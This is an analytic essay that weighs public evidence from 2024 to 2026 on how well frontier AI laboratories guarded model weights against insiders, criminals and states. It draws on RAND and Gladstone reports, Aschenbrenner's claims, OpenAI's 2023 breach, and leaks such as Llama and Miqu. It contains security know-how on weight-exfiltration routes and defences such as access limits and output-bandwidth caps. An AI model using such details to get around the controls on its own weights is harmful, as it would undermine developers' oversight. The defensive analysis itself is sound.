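Others besides Gladstone's anonymous sources criticised the laboratories' security. RAND found gaps in it, a former OpenAI employee criticised it under his own name, and in July 2024 the press revealed a break-in that OpenAI had kept quiet. Together with the laboratories' statements about their own defences, this evidence supports the claim, narrower than Gladstone's, that in 2024 the laboratories had not finished building defences against their own staff and professional criminals.

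### What RAND learned about the laboratories' defences

RAND relied on what people told it when it said that the laboratories had "not yet comprehensively implemented" its eight urgent measures. It names interviews as a primary source for its recommendations and describes no audit or test of any laboratory.

The list of measures is more informative than the verdict on them. Five of the eight belong to SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders:

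- cutting the number of people with access to the weights
- hardening the software through which staff use the weights
- running a programme against insider theft
- adding independent layers of defence
- hiring outside experts to attempt a realistic break-in

A laboratory that had not fully implemented these measures had not reached SL3. RAND thought that laboratories could complete most of its list within about a year if they made it a priority, so the gaps were not due to missing technology.

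The exception is confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted even while a chip is using them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured it, but Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the first GPU to support it had only recently come out. RAND judged that the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024, so laboratories that lacked it were waiting for their suppliers.

Nevo was a little more specific in that interview than RAND had been in print. He would not discuss particular companies, but he said the laboratories had not moved all copies of their weights into systems that control and record access, although they were working towards it. He also said hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the laboratories he thought took security most seriously.

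That figure is rough, and "access" can mean several things. Nevo pointed out that every customer who types a question into a chatbot has a very limited kind of access. An employee who can only send prompts is much less dangerous than one who can copy the whole file, and Nevo did not say how many of the hundreds could copy it.

### What Nevo's staff-access example depends on

If each of *n* employees has probability *p* of not stealing the weights, and they act independently, the chance that at least one steals them is 1 − *p*ⁿ. In Nevo's example, the chance of a leak is 64 per cent with 50 people who are each 98 per cent trustworthy. Other assumptions give very different answers.

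| People with full access | Each 98% trustworthy | Each 99% trustworthy | Each 99.9% trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 18% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 39% | 5% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 95% | 26% |

For 50 people, raising the assumed chance that each would not steal the weights from 98 to 99.9 per cent cuts the chance of a leak from 64 to 5 per cent. No employer can tell by judging character whether one employee in 50 or one in 1,000 would steal. Nevo defended 98 per cent as generous, because the weights are worth hundreds of millions of dollars and a spy might bribe employees, threaten them or appeal to their ideals. He said he did not know 50 people well enough to be that sure of them.

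The example also has no time limit, and the result would mean something different for a single year than for a whole career. Nevo's two figures are hard to combine. If hundreds of people could copy the weights and each had a 2 per cent chance of doing so, almost every laboratory would eventually suffer a theft. Either such thefts happen without anyone noticing, or 2 per cent is too high for the typical employee, who would need a buyer and a way to avoid getting caught.

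Whether employees act independently matters as much as the trust figure. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a foreign intelligence service tries to recruit a laboratory's staff. If it does, each employee has a 10 per cent chance of giving in, and if it doesn't, nobody steals anything. Each employee is still 98 per cent trustworthy on average, but the chance of a leak among 50 employees falls from 64 per cent to 20 per cent.

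This version also changes the practical advice. If the intelligence service does try to steal the weights, cutting access from 50 people to 20 only lowers its chance of success from 99 to 88 per cent. Restricting what each person can do would then help more than restricting the number of people. Nevo also recommended such restrictions, including letting researchers run any code they like on the weights but sending back only 100 bits of output per second. At that rate, extracting one terabyte would take about 2,500 years.

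### Leopold Aschenbrenner's account

Aschenbrenner worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the company fired him in spring 2024. In Situational Awareness, which he published that June, he wrote that laboratories were "barely able to defend against scriptkiddies", meaning amateurs who use other people's hacking tools. He claimed that thousands of people had access to the most important research secrets, that the laboratories did almost no background checks, and that they stored information in commercial services that were easy to hack. He also said that employees discussed their work at parties and that outsiders could look through the office windows.

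Nearly all of these examples concern research secrets. Aschenbrenner thought that securing weights "doesn't matter that much right now", because GPT-4 would be of little use to China without the methods behind it. He expected weights to become critical within a few years, once models could do AI research themselves. A spy looking through a window might learn an idea from a whiteboard, but could not copy a terabyte of weights that way. The essay is therefore weak evidence that an amateur could have stolen a leading model's weights in 2024.

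Aschenbrenner wrote about "labs" in general, but OpenAI is the only one he is known to have worked at, and some of his evidence came from other people. Friends had told him that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had tried to recruit almost everyone named on Google's Gemini paper. An unnamed security expert had told him that China could probably steal the weights of a future, far more capable model, even after a crash security programme, if it made the theft its top priority. He also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who said that China had fully penetrated every American laboratory but called this his "own assumption".

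Aschenbrenner gave a more specific account of his time at OpenAI in an interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, which Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises. He had written an internal memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing weights or key research secrets. Most of the colleagues and leaders who read it called it helpful. A few weeks later, he said, OpenAI suffered a major security incident, and he sent the memo to some members of the board. He then received a formal warning from human resources.

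OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner several months later, after he shared a document on safety and security with outside researchers. He says that he had removed everything sensitive from it, and that the company told him the earlier memo was the reason it was firing him instead of giving him another warning. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, told The New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised, but that they "did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

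The dispute over his dismissal matters less for the question of security than it may seem, because OpenAI does not deny that he raised concerns while he worked there, and he wrote the memo before he could have resented being dismissed. The memo is therefore better evidence of his honest opinion than the essay, which he published afterwards. However, the newspaper and podcast summaries don't include the weaknesses he listed in the memo, so outsiders cannot tell whether he had found a specific gap that exposed the weights or thought that a start-up's ordinary precautions were too weak against spies.

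### The 2023 break-in at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The New York Times made the breach public in July 2024, in an article that The Star republished as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Two people familiar with the incident told the Times that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI.

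Executives told the staff at a meeting in April 2023 but did not inform the public, the FBI or other law enforcement, because they believed the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The two sources were anonymous, but OpenAI later confirmed that an incident had occurred. CryptoSlate quotes Bourgeois as saying that the company had "addressed" it and told the board.

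The break-in is good evidence that outsiders could read OpenAI's internal discussions. If the executives were right about the hacker, doing so did not require the resources of a state. They may have been wrong, since an intelligence service can make an intrusion look like the work of one person, and OpenAI did not ask the FBI to check.

The breach is weaker evidence about weights, because a company can keep them on a few secured servers, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out in a later RAND report. OpenAI may have protected those servers much better than its messaging system. It is unclear from the published account whether the hacker tried to reach them and failed, which would count in OpenAI's favour, or never tried.

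The incident is also hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's account. The New York Times wrote that he sent his memo to the board after the breach and that he had alluded to the breach on a podcast. Aschenbrenner said he wrote the memo a few weeks before the incident. But Bourgeois said OpenAI had dealt with the 2023 break-in and told its board about it before Aschenbrenner joined the company. If so, he could not have written an internal memo shortly before the break-in. One of them may have misremembered the order of events, or Aschenbrenner may have meant a second incident. Until this is resolved, the memo and the break-in should not count as confirming each other.

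In the same week, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had patched a ChatGPT app so that it encrypted users' conversations. The earlier lack of encryption affected customers' privacy but gave nobody a way to access the weights.

### What the laboratories said about their own security

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat in late 2023 that he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect the file containing the weights of Claude, the company's model. He said the file received more of Anthropic's security resources than anything else. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told The New York Times that the company had begun investing in security "years before ChatGPT". These statements count against Aschenbrenner's claim that the laboratories treated security as an afterthought, particularly in Anthropic's case. But both men were describing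 their companies' efforts, and neither specified which attackers his company could stop.

The companies' formal promises had the same weakness, because a company can keep a promise to invest by spending almost any amount. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders to protect unreleased weights. OpenAI repeated the promise in October and added that it shared such weights only with Microsoft.

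In May 2024 sixteen companies signed a further set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared the detailed policies that companies had published. In every policy it studied, the developer committed to stronger protection for the weights of more dangerous models. These policies describe what companies intend to do when a model reaches some threshold, so they are poor evidence of how well companies protect their current models.

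Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, comes closer to rating the industry's existing security. It has five levels of protection for weights, numbered 0 to 4. Level 0, labeled "Status quo", consists of industry-standard controls such as multifactor login, basic limits on access and red-team tests. Level 1 corresponds roughly to RAND's SL3, and level 4 to SL5.

Aschenbrenner wrote that Google DeepMind "admit to being at level 0", with "only the most banal and basic measures". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, interprets the label the same way. Its author had expected Google to already be at level 2 or 3, given its reputation for security.

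However, Google DeepMind never states its own level. "Status quo" could refer to Google's protection, the industry's, or the protection that any model gets before tests show that it is dangerous. The framework's separate scale for preventing misuse also starts with a level 0 called "Status quo", which describes the ordinary safety training of models. This suggests that the label means a starting point for all models, though that starting point is still most likely Google's existing practice. If the critics are right, Google's protection was below SL3 in 2024. That would agree with what RAND had heard, but it would not mean that an amateur could take the weights.

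A laboratory below SL3 was not necessarily careless, because the right level of security depends on what a thief could do with the model. Google DeepMind planned to raise its protection when a model approached a dangerous capability, such as significantly helping a non-expert develop a known biological threat. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told The New York Times in 2024 that the theft of Anthropic's latest technology would "probably not" do great harm to society. This is a fair defence of moderate security for the models of 2024, although theft would also cause commercial loss. Laboratories still had good reason to start work on stronger defences, because RAND expected some of them to take about five years.

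Several specialists were worried about the future rather than the present. Nevo told VentureBeat that he was not concerned about current models but that laboratories were "not on track" to protect the weights from the attackers who would want them in a few years. A former member of Anthropic's security team gave a talk entitled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. A company can have adequate defences today and still be improving them too slowly, so these warnings do not show that the laboratories were already failing, although they are sometimes cited as evidence of it.

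### What later evidence adds

Anthropic made a more testable claim in May 2025, when it introduced stricter security alongside a new model, Claude Opus 4. It said it now had more than 100 security controls for its weights, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Nobody could access the weights without a second person's approval, and the company limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. RAND's experts had disagreed about such limits a year earlier.

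Anthropic did not claim that these controls would stop a state that specifically targeted it. Earlier that month, it had also narrowed its standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. In RAND's terms, the company claimed protection against the outside criminals in OC3 but not against all the insiders in that class.

Anthropic's announcement presented the controls as an increase in security, so the company presumably lacked some of them in 2024, as RAND's interviews had suggested. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had tightened its security by keeping some of its technology on isolated computers and blocking unapproved internet connections.

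Failures that came to light later are weaker evidence about 2024. In May 2025 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had posted a secret key on a public website. For about two months, anyone who found the key could have used it to send prompts to the company's private models. RAND's experts thought even amateurs had roughly even odds of exploiting this kind of basic mistake. But the key did not provide a copy of any weights, and one employee's error at xAI in 2025 is not evidence about security at OpenAI or Google in 2024.

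Readers can also mistake later company statements for reports on the companies' own defences. When Google DeepMind (2025) revised its framework, it recommended that the whole field adopt a minimum level of security for each dangerous capability. These recommendations do not show what level Google itself had achieved.

AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have had outside audits under SOC 2, a common commercial standard that business customers often require. The auditor checks whether a company has suitable controls for handling data and follows them. A good result is evidence against plain carelessness, but it does not show whether the company could stop a skilled team from stealing its weights, because the auditor does not hire such a team to try.

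Even RAND's specialists still had little evidence of how well laboratories were protected in 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that their lower security levels closely match good industry practice that most frontier developers "might already be implementing". The word "might" suggests that RAND had not measured the laboratories' defences in the two years since its first report.

### Protected against whom?

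A laboratory can be called poorly protected because criminals could steal from it or because the world's best intelligence services could. Laboratories are almost certainly vulnerable to those services, but so is nearly every organization. Even the NSA and the CIA have lost control of their own secret hacking tools.

A laboratory's failure against such attackers is weak evidence that it is careless. Suppose a top-priority state operation would succeed against 99 per cent of careless companies and 95 per cent of careful ones. Learning that it would succeed against a particular laboratory then multiplies the odds that the laboratory is careless by only about 1.04 (0.99 ÷ 0.95). If ordinary criminals would succeed against 60 per cent of careless companies but only 10 per cent of careful ones, learning that they would succeed against the laboratory multiplies those odds by six.

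Some of the most alarming statements about the laboratories are among the less informative. Rodriguez reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heard from security experts at major laboratories that China had "probably" penetrated them already and could take anything it really wanted. This is second-hand, and the experts were expressing an expectation that a security officer at a bank or a government ministry might well share about their own institution.

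Aschenbrenner suggested a fairer comparison, with other companies that have valuable secrets and no military protection. He pointed to trading firms that keep their secrets even though an employee could destroy the firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour, and to Google's protection of its customers' data. In his view, the laboratories could reach this standard with existing methods, and doing so would greatly improve their protection against everyday economic espionage. His evidence about the trading firms came from conversations, however, and a firm that had lost a secret would be unlikely to admit it.

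By this measure, the evidence that laboratories were poorly protected is weaker for outside criminals than for insiders. The one confirmed break-in from the period reached OpenAI's messages, and no public evidence shows that an ordinary criminal could then have taken the weights. Nevo reported that hundreds of people had access, which is consistent with RAND's finding that programmes against insider theft were incomplete. A Google engineer had also copied AI trade secrets, though no weights, from the company's network without being detected immediately. When Anthropic announced stronger defences in 2025, it did not claim that they would stop its most sophisticated insiders.

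## Were the reports independent of one another and of those who stood to gain?

RAND and Gladstone wrote their 2024 reports separately, but they interviewed people from the same few laboratories. Much of their later work reuses the 2024 evidence, so half a dozen warnings about stolen weights may rest on only two or three investigations. Some of the people involved also stood to gain if companies and officials worried more about theft.

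Gladstone delivered its plan three months before RAND published its final report, so it cannot have relied on that report, but it could have used RAND's interim version, which had been public since 2023. It is harder to tell whether the two teams relied on the same people, because although RAND names 18 of the experts who helped it, Gladstone's laboratory sources are anonymous. Some people probably spoke to both, since only a handful of companies train frontier models and each has few senior security staff.

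The experts RAND thanks include Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security, who told VentureBeat in 2023 how much effort his company put into guarding its weights. RAND's findings and Anthropic's own account are therefore not fully independent, since Clinton contributed to both.

### What the later documents added

RAND and Gladstone both followed up their 2024 reports. Gladstone's June 2024 policy guide for the US Congress was "distilled from" the plan it had written for the State Department, according to its press release (Gladstone AI, 2024). The company announced no new interviews or data, so anyone who cites both the guide and the plan is citing one investigation. The Harris brothers gathered new material for their 2025 report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, but its claim that states were regularly stealing weights comes from conversations from 2022 to early 2024.

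In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND studied how the government or the industry could get laboratories to adopt stronger security. Most of their evidence comes from other fields, such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, where they compared seven American schemes for enforcing security standards. They also held 17 interviews with federal officials, people in the AI industry and security specialists between January and March 2025. They had approached several dozen federal experts, but some were reluctant to talk during a change of administration. Relatively few of the interviewees worked at an AI laboratory at the time.

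Mitch and colleagues planned to ask industry interviewees which of RAND's security levels their laboratory had reached. The answers could have filled an important gap, since RAND had not reported any company's level in 2024, but Mitch and colleagues do not give them in their summary or conclusion.

Mitch and colleagues relied on a press report for the claim that laboratories were careless. They write that former employees had described "a lax approach to safety and security", and cite TIME's article of 11 March 2024 about Gladstone's plan. Gladstone got the claim from unnamed staff, TIME got it from Gladstone, and RAND got it from TIME. The claim also changed, since TIME's headline referred to "employees", not former employees.

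The newest of the RAND reports, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, contains more fresh data, but it is about research know-how, not weights. Twenty experts contributed to a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, half of them in person, and the team interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. Most were security specialists, and RAND lists only one participant under AI research. The team ended up with 44 attack vectors, most of them from the 2024 list, and added six specific to know-how, such as coaxing information out of staff in conversation.

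The workshop partly supports the 2024 findings. The experts again agreed about basic defences and the danger from insiders, and disagreed about the most costly measures. But two weeks before they met, RAND sent them homework that introduced its key definitions and asked them to rate attacks and defences. They could disagree with the 2024 judgements, but they were working within the framework that had produced them.

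The two reports' scores are not directly comparable either. In 2024 a score of 4 meant a 60 to 80 per cent chance of success. In 2025 the experts answered yes or no on whether each attack was feasible, and the team converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. Suppose every expert puts an attack's chance of success at 55 per cent and calls anything above 50 per cent feasible. They would all answer yes, which would presumably produce the top score, but the same estimate would have been a 3 in 2024. So if both reports give an attack a 5, the 2025 score only weakly confirms the 2024 one.

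| Later document | New evidence | What it takes from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Gladstone's guide for Congress (June 2024) | None announced | The plan for the State Department |
| The Harris brothers' second report (April 2025) | More than 100 interviews and a visit to a data centre | Earlier interviews, including the claim that states regularly stole weights |
| Mitch and colleagues (2025) | 17 interviews, few with current laboratory staff | RAND's security levels; Gladstone's account of careless laboratories, by way of TIME |
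| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues (2026) | A workshop with 20 experts and eight interviews, on know-how | RAND's classes of attacker, its security levels and most of its attack vectors |

The three RAND reports also have contributors in common. Henry Bradley co-wrote all three. Sella Nevo led the first, advised on the second and co-wrote the third, and Michael Vermeer of RAND reviewed the first and third. This overlap is normal for a research programme and keeps the definitions consistent, but a mistaken assumption from 2024 could survive because the people best placed to question it had already accepted it.

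The companies also use RAND's terms. Mitch and colleagues note that the security policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft draw on RAND's 2024 report, among other standards. A company's use of RAND's scale shows that it finds the scale useful, but doesn't confirm that the experts' scores are right or that a state wants the company's weights.

### How one source comes to look like several

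Circular reporting usually doesn't require dishonesty. A writer cites a respected publication without checking where it got its information, and the next writer cites both. Each citation can give the claim a more authoritative source but adds no evidence. Readers will probably trust the claim about lax security more in a RAND report than in a newspaper, although RAND's researchers were repeating what the newspaper had printed.

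*Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (Brito and Watkins, 2011) recounts an example from the run-up to the Iraq war. In September 2002 The New York Times reported that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. The article relied entirely on anonymous officials of the Bush administration. On the same day Vice President Dick Cheney cited it on television as public evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, although the claim had come from his own administration. Experts at the Department of Energy had concluded that the tubes were unsuitable for enrichment and were probably meant for artillery rockets.

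The Harris brothers likewise cited themselves, by way of The Washington Times, for their claim of regular theft. Unlike Cheney's audience, however, their readers can follow the link and see where the allegation came from, because the newspaper had named them.

Checking whether the reports are independent means tracing each claim to whoever first observed the fact and counting those observers rather than publications. Traced this way, the evidence that insiders knew of stolen weights comes from one set of conversations, whose participants are anonymous.

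### How many independent opinions are 32 experts worth?

People who have never read one another's work can still make the same mistakes. Two security chiefs who trained at the same agency, use the same software and attend the same conferences tend to overrate and underrate the same dangers. If both are wrong in the same direction, averaging their answers doesn't cancel the error.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much this matters. They showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones, and that the loss can be remarkably large. In the simplest case, all *n* experts are equally accurate, with errors of variance *v*, and *r* is the average correlation between any two experts' errors. If the errors are independent, the average of the experts' estimates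 has a variance of *v*/*n*. If they are correlated, the variance is *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. A panel is therefore as precise as this number of independent experts:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Experts asked | Worth if *r* = 0 | Worth if *r* = 0.1 | Worth if *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 32 (RAND's panel) | 32 | 7.8 | 3.1 |
| 200 (about as many as Gladstone interviewed) | 200 | 9.6 | 3.3 |

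If the correlation between the judgements of RAND's 32 experts is only 0.1, they count as about eight independent experts, and if it is 0.3, they count as about three. For a correlation of *r*, the number can never exceed 1/*r*, however many people are interviewed. At 0.3, going from 32 interviews to 200 adds the equivalent of one-fifth of an independent expert. Gladstone's large number of interviews is therefore less impressive than it sounds, at least where it asked people from similar backgrounds for the same kind of judgement.

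Nobody knows the value of *r*, which measures whether the experts on RAND's panel make the same errors. Agreement alone doesn't show this, because experts who all say that an attack is easy may share a prejudice or may all be right. To tell which, RAND would have needed each expert's scores on questions with known answers. But it published only one score per cell, and hardly any answers are known for the most capable attackers. The figures of 0.1 and 0.3 are illustrations, and the true value could lie outside that range.

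There is some evidence that the experts' backgrounds influenced their views. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted the value of expensive physical protection, such as soundproofing and shielding against leaked signals, while experts from the intelligence community mostly considered it essential against states. The intelligence experts may have known about operations that the others had not heard of, or each group may have favoured the problems it was trained to solve.

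If training does produce shared errors, a mixed panel is better than a uniform one of the same size. Suppose RAND's 32 experts came from two professions, 16 from each, with a correlation of 0.3 within each profession and zero between them. Each group would then be equivalent to 2.9 independent experts and the whole panel to 5.8, nearly double the 3.1 for a panel from a single profession. RAND's choice to combine officials, laboratory staff and people from the security industry was therefore a strength.

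The formula applies to estimates, such as the chance that a wiretap succeeds, and much less to observations. If one employee can prove that they opened an unprotected folder of weights, 31 colleagues having done the same does not make that employee more credible.

### Why more interviews cannot settle a rare event

A large number of interviews can mislead if their errors are correlated, or if a few extreme answers distort the result. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2016) examined how researchers arrived at enormous estimates of the cost of online crime. In a survey of 1,000 people, one person who claims to have lost $50,000 raises the average loss by $50, which adds $10 billion to an estimate for about 200 million adults. In a 2006 American survey of identity theft, the researchers discarded the answers of two of the roughly 5,000 people surveyed. Keeping them would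 have tripled the national estimate.

These errors mostly push estimates up rather than cancelling out, because nobody can report a loss below zero but there is no limit to how much someone can exaggerate. Florêncio and Herley compare this to surveys in which men report three to nine times as many female partners as women report male ones. The two averages must be equal in a closed population with equal numbers of men and women, but a few men who claim very large numbers create most of the gap.

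When an event is rare, false reports can outnumber true ones no matter how many people are surveyed. Suppose that one laboratory employee in 200 has seen real evidence of a theft of weights, and that one in 50 would falsely report one because of confusion, rumour or exaggeration. An investigator who interviews 200 people will hear about one true report and four false ones. Interviewing 2,000 people would produce about ten true reports and 40 false ones, the same proportion, so the only remedy is to check the individual reports.

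This objection applies to Gladstone's claim that insiders described regular thefts, because nobody has published details that would allow such a check. It applies much less to RAND's scores, because no single expert can push an average absurdly high on a scale that ends at 5. The scale does skew random mistakes, which can only raise a true score of 1 or lower a true score of 5. RAND's table gives amateurs many 1s and the most capable states many 5s, so such mistakes would make amateurs look slightly too dangerous and those states slightly too weak.

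### Who paid, and who stood to gain

RAND states that "gifts from RAND supporters" paid for the 2024 report, without naming the donors. In the 2025 report, it names one donor, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that spends heavily on reducing the risks of advanced AI, and states that donors have no influence over its findings. In the 2024 acknowledgements, RAND thanks Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, among those who helped with editing, reviewing and strategy, but this does not establish that the foundation paid for that report.

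Donors of this kind make no money from alarm about AI, but they do affect which questions researchers study. A foundation that worries about stolen weights will fund research on them, and the result may be perfectly sound. Three RAND reports on AI security in three years show that someone was willing to fund the subject, but their number is little evidence of how likely a theft is.

One of the RAND report's six authors, Dan Lahav, had a commercial interest. He headed Pattern Labs, an AI security company now called Irregular, and the report listed this affiliation. Irregular's website has a page on the report that presents Lahav as both a co-author and the company's chief executive, so the report also serves as publicity for the firm. RAND urgently recommends that laboratories hire outside specialists to attack their systems realistically, which is the kind of service that security companies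 sell. This is also standard advice that specialists with nothing to sell would give.

Gladstone AI's income depends more directly on official concern. It describes itself as a for-profit company that gets most of its revenue from government, and it sells training, consulting and AI products for national security. Officials who believe that AI is dangerous and hard to understand are likely to buy more of its training and advice. The State Department bureau that paid Gladstone $250,000 was deciding whether to take on AI, so it too might have gained new work from an alarming report.

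The same press release contains points in the company's favour. Gladstone says it has deliberately avoided money from investors and donors, which removes two other kinds of pressure. Edouard Harris writes that he and his brother, as founders of AI start-ups, were at first somewhat sceptical about regulating frontier AI, and that laboratory insiders changed their minds. If so, they did not set out to reach that conclusion, though the only evidence is their own word. Gladstone also says it was the first company to deliver an application built on GPT-4 to the US Air Force, so part of its business depends on the government *using* advanced AI.

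The laboratories' security staff, who gave RAND much of its information, had reasons both to overstate the threat and to play it down. A head of security can use a RAND report of a serious threat to ask for a larger budget. But the same person looks bad if the company has neglected simple precautions, and may fear alarming its customers. Colleagues in research also have a reason to play down the threat, because strict security slows their work.

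### The warning signs of threat inflation

A sceptic might suspect the reports of what political scientists call threat inflation. Brito and Watkins use the term to mean an attempt by elites to create concern "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". They argued in 2011 that American debate about cybersecurity showed the same symptoms as the debate before the Iraq war: claims that the public could not verify, different dangers lumped together, reporters who repeated officials uncritically, and companies that would profit from new spending.

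Sean Lawson, a communication researcher, made a related argument about scenarios in which hackers bring down whole societies. He compared these with real disasters, including blackouts, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Hurricane Katrina, as described in Technology Liberation Front's *Sean Lawson tempers cyber doom* (2011). In *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, he concluded that the scenarios are unrealistic. According to the publisher's summary of his *Cybersecurity Discourse in the United States* (2020), no cyberattack had come close to the predicted catastrophes after more than two decades of warnings.

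Outsiders cannot verify the evidence for Gladstone's claim of regular thefts. Brito and Watkins criticised a 2008 commission on cybersecurity for a similar fault. It announced that America was losing "a battle fought mainly in the shadows" but offered little evidence, apparently because its sources were secret. RAND's report has less of this problem, since only a few of its attack methods rest on secret cases.

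Both organisations also combine different threats, to different degrees. In *Cyber War* (2010), Richard Clarke and Robert Knake warned of derailed trains and poison gas, but most of the verifiable evidence concerned attacks that flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Brito and Watkins objected that such attacks don't show an ability to derail a train. The Harris brothers made a similar leap when they treated thefts of trade secrets and email as proof that insiders were right about weights. RAND puts theft and imitation on one list, but it largely keeps threats distinct by separating amateurs from states and scoring each method individually.

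A third sign is *claims that turn out to be wrong when checked*. Clarke and Knake suggested that a computer worm had contributed to the 2003 North American blackout, although the official investigation had found no malicious software involved. They also blamed hackers for a 2007 blackout in Brazil that investigators attributed to soot on the insulators. RAND's doubtful citations and figures are smaller mistakes, but most of those that affect the apparent size of the threat exaggerate it. A few errors cannot prove bias, and a team searching for examples of successful attacks will naturally make more mistakes that overstate the threat.

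The two reports differ most clearly in how they treat catastrophic scenarios. Gladstone warned of a catastrophe that could threaten human survival and called for urgent legislation. RAND also called its list of measures urgent, but it left open how far particular models need protection, "if at all". Mitch and colleagues were similarly restrained in 2025. They acknowledged little precedent for security failures at AI companies causing serious harm to society, and they included self-regulation among their four policy options.

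The scholarship on threat inflation deals less with theft itself. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) lists espionage, ransomware and attacks through suppliers among the immediate dangers that doomsday talk distracts people from. Brito and Watkins likewise call the risks from criminals and hostile states real and pressing. States have stolen secrets from technology companies many times, but no hacker has destroyed a society. These critics therefore give good reasons to doubt Gladstone's account of what a theft would lead to, but much weaker reasons to doubt that states would attempt one.

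The critics' work shows why funding and lack of independence are poor grounds for dismissing anyone. Brito and Watkins worked at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that generally favours less regulation. They took the phrase "cyber doom" from Lawson's working paper, which the centre also published, so the two critiques are not independent of each other. Florêncio and Herley worked for Microsoft, which might prefer lower estimates of online crime. These ties do not make their arguments wrong. Princeton CITP's *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either* rejected Brito and Watkins's conclusions by setting out their case and answering it.

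### When an interest matters

A source's interest in a claim matters most when readers can't check the claim themselves. Readers can verify that Russian spies broke into Microsoft through a software update, or recalculate the odds that one of 50 employees is disloyal, without knowing who funded RAND. The funding is more relevant to the claim that most top-level state operations remain secret, because readers have to trust the people who made it.

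RAND took precautions that a team trying to exaggerate would probably have avoided. It had Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, review the 2024 report alongside its own Michael Vermeer. It also printed its experts' disagreements, including those that weakened its case. Reviewers can test the logic and the public citations, but they cannot question an anonymous intelligence officer. Some doubtful citations remained, which suggests that the reviewers did not check every one.

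Security chiefs who told RAND that they had not finished limiting access to the weights were admitting that their own work was incomplete, which makes the admission more credible. Saying that no company could stop a top-priority state operation does not reflect badly on them and may even protect them, because few people would blame a security chief for failing to stop an attack that RAND's experts considered unstoppable.

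## Is there public evidence that a state has stolen AI weights, and what would its absence mean?

As of early December 2026, no government, court or laboratory is known to have publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a frontier model. The public record contains two leaks, one criminal conviction, some attempted or suspected spying, and a series of accusations about distillation.

| Case | What they got | Who did it | Who says so |
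|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 2023 | Weights | Apparently one person with permission to use them | Press reports; the files appeared online |
| Miqu, 2024 | Weights | An employee of a Mistral customer | Mistral's chief executive |
| Google documents, 2022–2023 | More than 2,000 pages on chips and data-centre software | Linwei Ding, a Google engineer | A jury |
| Emails to OpenAI staff, 2024 | Nothing, according to OpenAI | A suspected Chinese hacking group | OpenAI |
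| Spying on North American AI research, reported in 2026 | Not stated | A group that Google links to China | Google |
| Distillation of American models, since 2024 | The models' answers | Six Chinese companies | Three US agencies |

The 2023 break-in at OpenAI could be added to this list, but the company believed the hacker was a private individual. The Harris brothers' claim that states were regularly stealing weights is still an allegation, and it doesn't identify a laboratory, model or date.

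### The two leaks

Llama and Miqu are the only cases in the table in which weights escaped. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that, as he understood it, someone with legitimate access to Llama published it. An employee of a Mistral customer uploaded Miqu anonymously to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Nevo added that Miqu resembled Mistral Medium, which was not Mistral's best model. This may be why RAND counted it only as "arguably" a second leak of a leading model.

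The leaks support one part of the 2024 warnings. Nevo said that researchers learned from Llama's release how little protection a model's trained refusals offer once outsiders have the weights. But neither leak shows how often secret thefts are discovered, because the public learned of both from people who wanted to share the files, and a spy would want to keep them secret.

### What the Ding case proved

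Prosecutors charged Linwei Ding in March 2024, the same month Gladstone's plan became public. The Harris brothers later cited his case in support of their sources. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the evidence from his trial. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began setting up another. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

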